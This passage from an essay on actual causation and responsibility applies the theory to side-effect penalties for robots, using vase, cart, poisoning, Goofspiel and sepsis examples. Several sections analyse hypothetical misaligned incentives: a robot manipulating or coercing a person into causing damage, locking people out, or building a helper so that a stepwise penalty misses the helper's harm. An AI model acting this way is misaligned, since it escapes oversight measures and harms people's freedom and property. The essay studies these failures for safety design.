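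The only other link we can remove is the one from Billy's throw to Billy's hit, because Suzy's hit was enough to keep Billy's rock from hitting. Removing either link leaves no path from Billy's throw to the shattering. The shattering doesn't depend on his throw in the original model either, so his throw is not a cause.

Suppose Suzy has poor aim, so that SH may be 0 or 1 if she throws and must be 0 if she doesn't. If she throws and misses, and Billy's rock shatters the bottle, her throw is not a cause. Without it, her rock would still not have hit, so Billy's hit and the shattering keep their actual values. If she doesn't throw, her failure to throw is not a cause either, because she might have thrown and missed, and Billy's rock would still have shattered the bottle. Beckers recommends this equation over adding a separate variable for Suzy's accuracy. A variable of that kind led to an agent's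 staying at home being counted as a cause under the 2021 definition.

The simplified models also give a reason for ignoring backups. Scientists usually adopt the simplest model that fits their experiments, but the next experiment may produce an outcome they have never seen. A model with fewer links allows more outcomes, so it remains possible, though less plausible with each link removed. Beckers takes a claim of actual causation to mean that the outcome depends on the action in at least one of the remaining candidate models. Such claims are useful because they can show that all of these candidates are wrong.

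That is a good reason for someone who is still learning how the room works. It is less convincing for a designer who already knows how carts and vases behave and wants to set a penalty, because the simplified models represent doubts that this designer doesn't have.

### Whether to toss the coin again

Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, also lets equations have several outcomes, but uses a different rule for which values an intervention preserves. Every variable that is not downstream of the intervention keeps its value, while those downstream are determined again and may come out differently. This happens even if the intervention only sets a variable to the value it already had.

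Suppose Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads. "If Alice had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is true for Beckers and false for Barbero. They also disagree when an intervention changes something that makes no difference later. Suppose a robot can enter by the left or the right door and reaches the same floorboard either way, where its weight gives the vase an even chance of falling. The robot uses the left door and the vase falls. Under Beckers's rule, the vase would also have fallen if the robot had used the right door, because the robot would have ended up in the same position, whereas under Barbero's rule the vase might not have fallen.

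Beckers considers this a defect. Researchers in causal inference normally assume "consistency", which means that setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing. On this view, Barbero confuses a counterfactual about the toss that took place with a prediction about another toss.

In a revised version of the paper, Barbero replies with a policy example. The Swiss government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg, and it lands heads, which means peace. Under Beckers's rule, the counterfactual "if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been no war" is true. Anyone who used that counterfactual to choose a policy would conclude that deciding by coin toss is safe. Under Barbero's rule, they would see that the next toss might lead to war.

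Barbero also mentions a possible reply, credited to Beckers, that counterfactuals are about the past and that they also predict the future under deterministic laws only by luck.

For impact measures, Beckers's rule is better for attribution after the event. In the model with only C and V, the vase is downstream of the robot, so giving the vase a fresh chance whenever we compare an idle robot with inaction would bring back the spurious differences (18%) that arise from independent draws. When the robot is planning its next run, it needs the fresh chances that Barbero insists on, because there is no outcome to preserve yet.

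### Possible and certain causes

An agent often knows what it did but not how the environment responded. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) splits every action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. A sequence of the agent's actions produces a tree of possible executions, with a branch for each possible reaction.

In their example, a robot sends a message from location A and then moves to B, C and D in turn. B and C are risky, so arriving at either may leave the robot vulnerable to interference, while D is safe. The robot turns out to be vulnerable at the end. The tree has four branches:

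| On reaching B | On reaching C | At the end | Causes of the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes vulnerable | a second hazard occurs | vulnerable | the move to B |
| becomes vulnerable | nothing happens | vulnerable | the move to B |
| nothing happens | becomes vulnerable | vulnerable | the move to C, and indirectly the move to B |
| nothing happens | nothing happens | not vulnerable | none |

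The observation that the robot is vulnerable rules out the last branch. An action possibly caused the effect if it is a cause in at least one of the remaining branches, and certainly caused it if it is a cause in all of them. The move to B certainly caused the vulnerability, and the move to C possibly caused it. The message and the move to D are not possible causes.

The number of branches can double with every risky action. Khan and colleagues avoid listing them all by turning a question about a sequence into an equivalent question about the same sequence without its last action. They repeat this until the question is only about the starting state.

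The categories of possible and certain cause suit an investigator with an incomplete log, but they are too coarse for setting a penalty. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of being the cause and an action with a 99% chance are both possible causes. Certain causes also include steps that merely put the robot in position. In the third branch, the move to B counts only because the robot had to be at B before it could go to C. By the same reasoning, entering a room would count as a certain cause of anything the robot then broke inside it.

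### Raising the probability along the actual path

Luke Fenton-Glynn's account keeps the numbers. As Urbaniak and colleagues describe the full version of 2017, it takes the original Halpern–Pearl definition and replaces the test of whether the outcome would have changed with a test of whether it became more likely. Let W be the variables that are not on the path from the action to the effect, and w* their actual values. C = c is a cause of E relative to an alternative c′ if

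P(E | do(C = c), W = w*) > P(E | do(C = c′), W = w*),

where do(C = c) means that we set C to c by intervention. The inequality must also hold when we fix any of the events that actually followed on that path, the requirement that cleared near misses in the simplified version.

According to Urbaniak and colleagues, Fang revised the account in 2022 to correct its verdicts on voting, trumping and overdetermination. In Fang's version, one conditions on the actual situation before working out how the probability would have changed. Urbaniak and colleagues also report that Maldonado and colleagues (2025) used Fenton-Glynn's definition to find out why a robot spilled what it was pouring and to choose a correction.

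Requiring a higher probability prevents the detour from counting as a cause of the breakage, since the detour lowered the risk. But it gives the wrong answer for the robot that cut the vase's risk from 50% to 10% by blocking a stumbling person with its cart, and then knocked the vase over. A model with one variable for the action and one for the vase has the same form in both cases: the action lowered the risk, and the vase broke anyway. The robot's action is therefore a cause in both cases under "might" dependence and in neither under probability raising. Most people would blame the robot with the cart and excuse the one on the detour. To get both right, a modeller has to add variables for what happened between the action and the breakage.

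Urbaniak and colleagues replace the verdict with a score based on randomly drawn contingencies. The score is the share of draws in which changing the action removes the effect and keeping the action preserves it. Fenton-Glynn's account has no counterpart to the second condition. In their ten checks against actual causality, Urbaniak and colleagues compared gaps between scores, so the checks support the ranking of causes more than the exact values.

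In the desert example, when the pathologist finds cyanide, the poisoner scores 1/3 and the shooter 5/24, or about 0.21. Urbaniak and colleagues intend this result because they think a preempted cause should keep some of the responsibility. A robot whose cart hit the empty stand a second too late would still receive part of the penalty.

The exact scores are harder to defend. In a variant, the dose of cyanide kills only 10% of the time, and it does kill the traveller. The poisoner's score falls from 1/3 to 5/24 because the model has an extra variable for whether the poison was fatal, which spreads the average over more contingencies. Urbaniak and colleagues present the drop as a sensible discount for an unreliable cause, but they calculate the score given that the poison was fatal, so the 10% figure doesn't affect it. A poison that killed 99% of the time would also score 5/24 in that model.

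### Two carts and one broken vase

Suppose two robots drive their carts into the stand at the same moment. Either cart alone has a 50% chance of breaking the vase, and the two together have a 75% chance. The vase breaks, and nothing in the room shows which cart broke it.

If we put all the chance into the context, we have to invent hidden facts. Each cart could have its own coin toss that decides whether its blow is strong enough to break the vase. Once the vase has broken, three combinations are equally likely: only the first blow was strong enough, only the second was, or both were. Or a single draw could set the vase's strength, so that half of all vases break under one blow, a quarter need two, and a quarter survive both.

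Both models give the same breakage rates and the same probability, 1/3, that the first robot's action passes the but-for test. They differ under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. With separate coins, the first robot's action is a cause or part of one with probability 2/3, because in the remaining third of cases only the second blow was enough to break the vase. With a single draw for strength, the probability is 1, because either both blows were needed and each was a cause, or one blow alone was enough and each was part of a joint cause.

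A set-valued equation needs no hidden facts, since it allows V to be either 0 or 1 if at least one cart hits the stand. The vase might have survived if the first robot had stayed away, so that robot's action is a cause, and the same holds for the second robot. Both actions are also causes on Fenton-Glynn's account, because each robot raised the risk from 50% to 75%.

Khan and colleagues allow only one action at a time, so a modeller must decide which cart to list first. Each robot is then a possible cause, but neither is a certain one. If we add the 50% chances to the tree, then given that the vase breaks, the probability that the robot listed first broke it is two thirds, and the probability that the other did is one third, purely because of the order in which they were listed.

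| Account | Verdict on each robot, given that the vase broke |
|---|---|
| But-for test, averaged over contexts | a cause with probability 1/3 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl, a coin for each cart | a cause or part of one with probability 2/3 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl, one draw for the vase's strength | a cause or part of one with probability 1 |
| Set-valued equation | a cause |
| Possible and certain causes | possibly a cause |
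| Fenton-Glynn's account | a cause |

The score proposed by Urbaniak and colleagues is the same for both robots by symmetry. If we change one robot's action at a time and leave the other's as it was, the score is 0.25 in either hidden model, before we take into account that the vase broke.

If each blow either cracks the vase or doesn't, there is a fact about which cart broke it, even if nobody knows which. The figure of 2/3 then expresses ignorance, and a better camera could show which cart it was. If the vase instead gives way by chance under the combined strain, like the rope that two people pull, both carts broke it, and there is no further fact about which one did.

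A penalty can still work without that answer, but the choice of rule matters. Suppose again that the straight line is worth 10 and the detour 9, and that a robot loses 3 whenever its action counts as a cause of a breakage. The second robot takes the straight line.

| Rule for the first robot | Straight line | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, averaged over contexts | 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 | 9 |
| "Might" dependence | 10 − 2.25 = 7.75 | 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 |
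| Probability raising | 10 − 2.25 = 7.75 | 9 |

With the but-for test, the robots partly excuse each other, as they do without chance, so the first robot also drives into the stand. "Might" dependence has the same effect because it counts even the detour as a cause. If the first robot takes the detour and the second breaks the vase, the vase might have survived had both driven at it. Only probability raising gives the first robot a reason to take the detour.

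## Effects that run through other agents

In the examples so far, the person either stumbled into the vase or stayed away from it. Suppose instead that the robot moves the vase from a high shelf to a low table because the shelf is in its way. A person who could not reach the shelf then picks up the vase and smashes it. Did the robot cause the breakage?

Let M = 1 if the robot moves the vase, U = 1 if the person is in the mood to smash things, K = 1 if the person smashes the vase, and V = 1 if the vase breaks. Then K = M · U and V = K, and on this run every variable is 1. The vase would have survived if the robot had left it on the shelf, so the robot's action passes the but-for test and counts as a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The person's action is a cause for the same reason. But most people would say that the person broke the vase and the robot only moved it.

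An impact measure needs a rule for effects that run through other agents, because much of what a robot does in a shared room changes what people do next.

### Separating the robot's effects from people's reactions

A 2018 attempt at a rule builds up the comparison in three stages. It assumes that the designer can identify every agent involved, that the machine can perfectly predict what they will all do, and that side effects are separate events, such as "this vase breaks". Let effects(π_H, π_M) be the set of all immediate and delayed effects that follow if the human uses policy π_H and the machine uses policy π_M.

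In a one-off situation, the person and the robot each act once, at the same moment, so neither can react to the other. The robot's effects are then the members of effects(π_H, π_M) that are not in effects(π_H, nothing). This comparison with inaction from the start works well here.

In a stationary situation, both sides act many times, but no action changes which later actions are possible or what they do. Imagine a panel of buttons, each of which breaks a different vase. The person sees the robot press one button and decides to press another. If the person would have pressed nothing beside an idle robot, the one-off comparison charges the robot for both vases. The rule therefore lets the person in the imagined run act as if they had watched the robot carry out its policy, although the robot does nothing. If π_H | π_M stands for those actions, the robot's effects are

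effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, nothing).

The person's button now breaks its vase in both runs, so the only remaining difference between them is the robot's own vase. Holding the person's actions fixed this way resembles using a contingency in a structural definition.

Real rooms are not stationary, because earlier actions change what later ones can do. The person could smash the vase only because the robot had moved it. If we hold the person's actions fixed but leave the vase on the shelf, the person grasps at nothing and the vase survives, so the robot is again blamed for the person's choice.

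The iterative version of the rule goes through the robot's plan one step at a time. For each step t, it compares a run in which the robot follows its plan through step t with a run in which it stops one step earlier. The rule does not attribute the breakage to the robot as long as both runs leave out whatever the person does after step t. At the step where the robot moves the vase, the two runs differ only in where the vase stands. At the step where the person smashes it, the vase is on the table in both runs and breaks in both.

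This version needs to be corrected so that it counts an effect only if the effect also occurs, at the same moment, in the full run. Suppose the robot pushes a vase off the table and catches it. The vase doesn't break in the full run, but it does break in a run where the robot stops acting between the push and the catch. Without the correction, the rule would count that broken vase as a side effect. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people.

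| What happens | One-off | Stationary | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knocks the vase over | robot pays | robot pays | robot pays |
| The person sees the robot press a button and presses another | robot pays for both | robot pays for its own | robot pays for its own |
| The person smashes a vase that the robot moved | robot pays | robot pays | robot does not pay |

### Manipulating people or controlling them

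The iterative rule excuses the robot whether the person smashes the vase on a whim or because the robot threatened them. It therefore offers no protection against a robot that can get people to do its damage for it.

Penalizing the robot for how people react to it creates the opposite incentive, to keep them from doing anything. Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it stops people from having effects as well as avoiding its own.

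An example with invented numbers shows both incentives. The robot's reward is 10 for the straight line and 9 for the detour. The measure depends only on whether the vase breaks, and the penalty is 3 if it does. In one room the vase is too heavy to lift, but the robot can pressure the person into smashing it, which causes a delay that lowers the reward by 0.5. In another room the robot can move the vase to the low table without losing any reward. The person then smashes it in 40% of runs, unless the robot locks them out first, which also lowers the reward by 0.5.

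| Room | What the robot does | Robot pays for reactions | Robot does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy vase | takes the detour | 9 | 9 |
| | drives into the vase | 7 | 7 |
| | pressures the person to smash it | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Light vase | takes the detour | 9 | 9 |
| | moves the vase, leaves the person alone | 8.8 | 10 |
| | locks the person out, moves the vase | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the impact measure does not penalize the robot for the person's reactions, the robot behaves well with the light vase but manipulates the person when the vase is heavy. If the measure does penalize the robot for those reactions, it takes the detour around the heavy vase but locks the person out when the vase is light. According to the 2018 analysis, impact measures lie on a continuum between these two faults. Measures at one end give the robot a reason to take away people's freedom to act, and those at the other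 work only if the robot would never corrupt anyone.

A critic objected that locking a person out is also a large effect. If the measure added a penalty of 3 for it, locking the person out would score 6.5 in the example, and the robot would take the detour instead. Penalizing the robot for people's reactions might then just make it careful about influencing them. The reply was that nobody knows how to count "stopping people from having effects" as an effect without also giving the robot a strong reason to offset what it has done.

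The critic suspected that the real conflict was between penalizing manipulation and discouraging offsetting. The stepwise baseline, which replaces only the agent's last action with inaction, removes the reason to offset but can leave manipulation unpenalized. A baseline of inaction from the start penalizes manipulation but gives the agent a reason to offset.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalized when it moves the vase, because the rollout predicts what the person will do. After that, the baseline includes the person's reaction, so the robot gains nothing by stopping the person. But it still has a reason to lock the door before it touches the vase.

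Another objection concerned delayed effects, such as the fall of the vase on the conveyor belt. The reply was that both simulations continue indefinitely, so the rule counts the breakage once, at the step that caused it. This works for the belt because nobody has to act again for the vase to break. The critic also wanted the rule to cover any process that reacts to the robot, not only humans. That would need some limit, since a motion sensor that drops the vase when the robot rolls past also reacts to the robot.

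A different approach would penalize every difference from what would have happened without the robot, including differences in what people do. The robot could then gain nothing by manipulating people or freezing them in place. But it could also do little that was useful, and it might still offset its own work. If it deflected an asteroid that would have killed everyone, everything people did afterwards would differ from the history in which they died, so the robot would have a reason to stop them.

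It is also unclear what that history would contain. If a new AI system did nothing, its owners would probably decide it was faulty and build a different one.

### When a free act breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves an earlier person of criminal responsibility for the result. This applies only if the later person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not working together.

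The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out the conditions in more detail for English-speaking legal systems. The later person must contribute significantly to the harm, usually on purpose or recklessly, and the first person must not have supplied the motive. The later person must also be in control of their movements, free from coercion by threats, necessity or legal duty, and a responsible agent, which excludes small children and people who are insane or very drunk.

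The person who smashed the vase on a whim meets all these conditions, so the law would treat the breakage as that person's doing. If the robot had paid or threatened the person, or if the person were a toddler, the law would trace the breakage back to the robot. The iterative rule does not make these distinctions.

However, courts have found the rule hard to apply. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that "free, deliberate and informed" does not explain what English courts decide. In one case, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. The refusal was deliberate and informed, but the attacker was still guilty of causing the death. In another, a man supplied heroin to an addict, who injected it and died. The House of Lords treated the injection as a free act that broke the chain of causation, although philosophers often use addiction as an example of unfree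 action.

In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw acid over a former partner, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. Doctors in Belgium later lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions were free choices that broke the chain of causation between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury did not convict her of murder.

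English judges have also disagreed about what makes an act informed. In the Field case, the prosecution alleged that a man had given his older companion whisky, intending to kill him with it. The companion, who had also taken a sedative, drank the whisky knowingly and died. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the companion's decision to drink was not informed, because he did not know of the man's intention. In *Benjamin Field And The King* (2026), the same court reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that a secret intention did not change the act of drinking. It quashed the murder conviction, ordered a retrial and gave the prosecution leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

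The disagreement matters for robots. Suppose one robot moves the vase to the low table because it needs the shelf space, and another does so because it wants the vase broken and predicts that the person will break it. On the reasoning of 2026, the person's act is equally free in both cases. A measure that stopped tracing effects at free acts would therefore let a robot steer people by arranging their surroundings, provided it did not threaten or mislead them. Under a contrary legal maxim, no harm is too remote if someone intended it. A measure that applied this maxim would have to depend on the robot's aims as well as its effects.

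### Can we define coercion without a value judgement?

A person can cause a forest fire by lighting it, by persuading someone else to light it, by carelessly provoking someone into lighting it, or by setting off a long chain of events that leads someone to light it. Each of these passes the but-for test if the fire would not otherwise have started. A designer who wants to excuse some of them has to specify what separates influence from coercion.

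Let T = 1 if the robot threatens the person and U = 1 if the person gives in to threats. Then K = T · U, which has the same form as the equation for the moved vase, so the equations don't help distinguish the two cases.

How reliably an influence works isn't enough to tell us whether it is coercion. Reliability does separate a threat, which nearly everyone gives in to, from leaving a vase within reach, which leads few people to smash it. But nearly everyone also holds a door open when asked, and asking isn't coercion.

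It is also not enough that refusing has an unwelcome consequence. A shopkeeper who won't hand over a vase without payment attaches such a consequence to not paying, as a gunman does to not obeying. They differ in what they are entitled to do, since the shopkeeper has a right to keep the vase and the gunman has no right to shoot.

The legal conditions contain the same kind of judgement, since they mention culpability, coercion and responsible agency. According to the Encyclopedia, lawyers still dispute whether this part of causation is a matter of fact or of policy. The value judgement seems hard to avoid in an impact measure. A designer can make it in advance, for example by listing threats, lies and bribes as forbidden means, but the list will reflect the designer's views about how to treat people.

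### What an agent knew when it acted

A more modest aim is to treat other agents' responses correctly without deciding which of them are free. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) do this by adding to the causal model each agent's "information state", which is whatever the agent bases its decision on, such as what it has seen and remembers. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

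In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

If we remove only the first poisoning, the assassin finds clean water at the second chance and poisons it. To save the victim, we have to set both choices to "don't poison". The but-for test for groups of actions therefore counts the first poisoning and the later decision not to poison, together, as the cause. This result is odd because it implies that leaving the water alone helped to kill the victim.

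Triantafyllou and colleagues respond with a requirement called counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the counterfactual run. At the second chance, the assassin would have seen clean water instead of poisoned water, so the decision not to poison is ineligible and becomes part of the contingency. The first poisoning is therefore the cause.

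In their second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death because, if we hold the poison fixed in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

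Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard by also requiring the cause and the contingency together to be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's action doesn't need to be included.

Their full definition combines the two requirements:

1. Find a smallest set of actions such that some alternative choice of those actions prevents the outcome.
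2. The actions whose agents would be in the same information state in the alternative run form the cause.
3. The actions whose agents would be in a different information state form the contingency.

If the robot pads the left side of the vase and a vandal, seeing this, kicks the vase from the right, the definition correctly names only the vandal's kick as a cause of the breakage. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the robot would also be a cause, because padding on the right would have stopped that kick.

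The person's action doesn't excuse the robot that moved the vase to the low table. The vase would have survived if the robot had left it on the shelf or if the person had left it alone. Changing only one agent's action doesn't change that agent's information state, so each action is a cause by itself. The definition corrects for the fact that agents respond to what they see, but it gives no special status to free choices.

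It also does not solve the problem of the lured visitor, who walks close to the vase only because it is padded. Without the padding, the visitor would have seen a bare vase, so the visitor's path becomes the contingency and the padding still counts as the cause of the vase's survival.

### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to test how often the older definitions violate the two requirements. Each of four players holds cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, the top card of a shuffled deck sets the number of points at stake, and all players reveal one of their cards at the same time. The team with the higher total wins the points, and neither team wins them if there is a tie.

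The two players on one team were the agents under study. They followed simple fixed rules, such as playing the card that matches the prize, while their opponents played partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers collected 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the actions that caused these failures.

Even in a small game, an outcome can have many causes. In one game with N = 5, the prizes came up in descending order and everyone matched them, so the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues considered only combinations of up to four actions, and found 19 minimal combinations of changed actions and contingencies that would have given the agents a win. Either agent could have turned the draw into a win by playing a lower card in the first round. One agent had three such cards to choose from and the other had two.

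With N = 6, the agents take 12 actions in total. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included two or more of these actions in causes in at least half of the games, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. The modified definition also typically produced at least four non-minimal causes per game, and most games had 13 or more causes. The largest combined change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting these violations ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to calculate responsibility.

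The maximum changes come from the most affected games, so they are not typical. The researchers also judged the older definitions by their own requirements, so the counts measure how often the definitions disagree, not which of them is right. Still, they disagree often enough to matter for a penalty. The method also requires every agent's policy and every random draw, which a robot would rarely know about the people around it.

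### Measuring the part that passes through other agents

Instead of asking whether the robot was a cause, we can ask how much of its effect passed through someone else. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define this quantity by comparing three runs:

- In the actual run, the robot and everyone else act as they did.
- In the alternative run, the robot takes a different action and everyone responds naturally.
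- In the mixed run, the robot takes its actual action, but the chosen agents act as they would have in the alternative run. All other agents act as they actually did.

The agent-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in the mixed run minus its probability in the actual run. The total effect is the probability of the outcome in the alternative run minus its probability in the actual run.

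In the vase room, the chosen agent is the person, and the alternative is that the robot does not interfere with the vase or the person.

| What the robot did | Actual run | Alternative run | Mixed run | Part of the effect that passes through the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocked the vase off the shelf | broken | whole | broken | none |
| Moved the vase, and the person smashed it | broken | whole | whole | all |
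| Threatened the person, who smashed the vase | broken | whole | whole | all |

The measure separates damage the robot does directly from damage it causes through the person, but it doesn't separate a threat from an ordinary change in surroundings. A designer could penalize the two kinds of damage at different rates. The robot would again have an incentive to manipulate people if damage caused through them went unpenalized, and to control them if that damage were penalized at the full rate. The designer can adjust this trade-off by changing the rate, but can't remove it.

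An older method, path-specific effects, blocks some of the arrows in a causal graph and measures the effect carried by the rest. It compares only two runs, and Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues show why two are not enough. Suppose an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician may override it. The clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and looks only at the patient's condition. A different early treatment would change that condition and so change what the clinician did later, but the natural path-specific effect is always zero because it blocks the treatment's influence on the patient. Unblocking that arrow allows the measured effect through the clinician to be nonzero even if the clinician never overrides the AI.

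Data alone, even from experiments, cannot determine an agent-specific effect. The researchers therefore assume that the possible values of each variable have an order, and that a higher random draw never produces a lower value. With two outcomes, this gives the threshold model of the shaken vase, in which a stronger jolt breaks every vase that a weaker one would. They tested the method in a simulated world where they knew the true order, and found that using a wrong order could cause large errors.

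They also ran a sepsis simulation in which the clinician overrode the AI less often at higher trust levels. From failed treatments, they selected individual actions for which an alternative would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, meaning that the better suggestion would have helped largely because the clinician would have responded differently. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician always followed the AI, while the path-specific effect remained above zero.

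Adding the part of an effect that passes through agents to the part that passes through the physical state can count the same effect twice. For the moved vase, the total effect of leaving it on the shelf is −1, meaning one fewer broken vase. If only the person's behaviour changes, the vase survives on the table, which gives −1. If only the vase's position changes, the person reaches for an empty table, which also gives −1. The two parts therefore sum to −2.

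*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring the agents' share of the effect first and assigning the rest to the state. In one simulated sepsis case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. The paper attributes 45.6% of this effect to the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

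But the result depends on which part we measure first. For the moved vase, the method measures the agents' part first and assigns them the whole effect. If we measured the state's part first, the method would assign the whole effect to the vase's position. The numbers add up correctly either way, so we can't use them to decide whether to blame the robot or the person.

### Agents that the robot builds

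A robot can also act through an agent it builds. Stuart Armstrong shows in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a penalty based on the stepwise baseline can then fail to count the damage. Suppose the robot builds a helper, switches it on and does nothing from then on. At every later step, the actual state and the baseline state are the same because the robot's last action was to do nothing, so the penalty is zero even if the helper breaks every vase in the building.

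Comparing with inaction from the start avoids this problem if the measure depends only on the state of the room. In that baseline the robot never built a helper, so a vase that the helper breaks counts the same as one that the robot breaks.

Krakovna replied that this is the familiar problem of delayed effects, which rollouts are meant to solve. When the robot switches the helper on, the rollout from the new state includes everything the helper will do, while the rollout from the baseline state includes none of it. The robot is therefore penalized for the helper's effects as soon as it switches the helper on, provided that the measure responds to them. The measure may miss those effects if it scores only what the robot itself could achieve. Krakovna suggested choosing goals for the measure that a helper's activity would necessarily affect.

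Armstrong answered that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the robot creates the helper. This weakens measures meant to limit an agent's power, because a rule that the robot must not become able to do something turns into a rule that the helper must not actually do it. Armstrong also argued that the penalty the helper triggers has to be larger than the penalty for doing the task in other ways, and a capable helper might keep its own penalty small.

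They also disagreed about whether the designer has to define what a created agent is. Krakovna thought not, because the measure only needs to identify the state before the helper existed. Armstrong thought the definition was necessary and perhaps impossible to give. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compares a helper with a rolling boulder. Measuring a helper's power means asking what it could do if it chose differently, which makes no sense for a boulder. But a helper's path depends on its program just as much as a boulder's depends on its momentum, so it is hard to say why the question makes sense only for the helper.

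The same problem affects any rule that excuses a robot for other agents' choices. If the helper counts as an agent, the robot is excused for the helper's choices too. The legal conditions would prevent this, since the robot supplied the helper's motives, but a general-purpose measure doesn't include those conditions. One reader of Armstrong's article thought the loophole existed because the penalty did not distinguish helpers from humans. The reader considered a simple fix, which was to also penalize the robot when other agents became better at the measured goals. That would bring back clinginess, because the robot would have a reason to hold people back.

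In another comment on the article, a reader asks who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and the reader predicts that impact measures will need similar details about their surroundings. Alex Turner, who helped to develop the stepwise baseline, disagreed. He called responsibility a "red herring" in impact measurement and said that simple measures already worked in complex environments. That is evidence that a penalty can make an agent careful without a theory of responsibility, but it doesn't settle how the penalty should treat a robot whose helper or human visitor breaks the vase.

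## Dividing responsibility for a shared side effect

A penalty has to be a number, but most accounts of causation give only a yes or a no. If two robots both caused a breakage, the designer still has to decide how much to penalize each one. One approach grades each robot by how close it came to being decisive. Another divides the total penalty among the robots.

### The degree of responsibility

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, each vote for Mr B is a cause of the victory, exactly as it would be if the result were 6–5. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, thought that each voter was less responsible for the 11–0 result, and proposed a measure that shows this. If an action is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

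1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the action. If the action is not a cause, the degree is 0.

If the vote is 6–5, any of the six could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. If it is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one voter could reverse the result, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6. If it is 1,001–0, k = 500 and the degree is 1/501.

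Now suppose two carts hit the vase at the same moment, and either blow is enough to break it. The first robot becomes decisive once we remove the second, so k = 1 and its degree is 1/2. The second robot's degree is also 1/2. If the first cart arrives a second earlier, holding fixed that the second did not hit the vase is enough, as before. Nothing has to change, so the first robot has degree 1 and the second 0. (Chockler and Halpern's introduction gives 1/2 for the rock-thrower in the equivalent case, but their worked example gives 1.)

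These degrees need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 vote they add up to 6, and in the 11–0 vote to 11/6. Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024), in *Quantifying agents' causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, object that the measure can attribute far too much or too little responsibility. That is a fault if responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among the agents. But if a vase breaks only when two carts hit it together, it seems reasonable to hold each robot fully responsible, since either could have saved the vase by staying away.

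### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that the facts of the case are known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, but perhaps deserves no blame if nobody knew that the drug was dangerous for such patients.

They therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the probabilities that the agent assigned to different situations before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

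Suppose the robot in the vase room is about to drive into the stand and believes there is a 10% chance that the person will knock into the stand at the same moment. Its degree of responsibility will be 1/2 if the person does and 1 otherwise, so its degree of blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. The robot can calculate its degree of blame before it moves, so blame is more useful for planning. After the vase breaks, the degree of responsibility is more useful to the vase's owner.

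An agent that never looked for the person would have different beliefs, so it might get a different degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest that what the agent should have believed may matter more than what it did believe, as in legal arguments. The designer then needs a standard for how much a robot should find out. Neither number measures moral responsibility, because both leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives it had.

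An investigator who does not know the random draws can also average over them, using evidence collected afterwards rather than the agent's beliefs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, sample contexts that fit the record and average each agent's degree of responsibility over them. Finding all the causes is intractable in general, so they also developed a faster search. In tests on three card games, the search almost always beat simpler methods. But when the record left too many contexts possible, even unlimited computing might not have produced a good estimate.

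### How readiness to try again lowers responsibility

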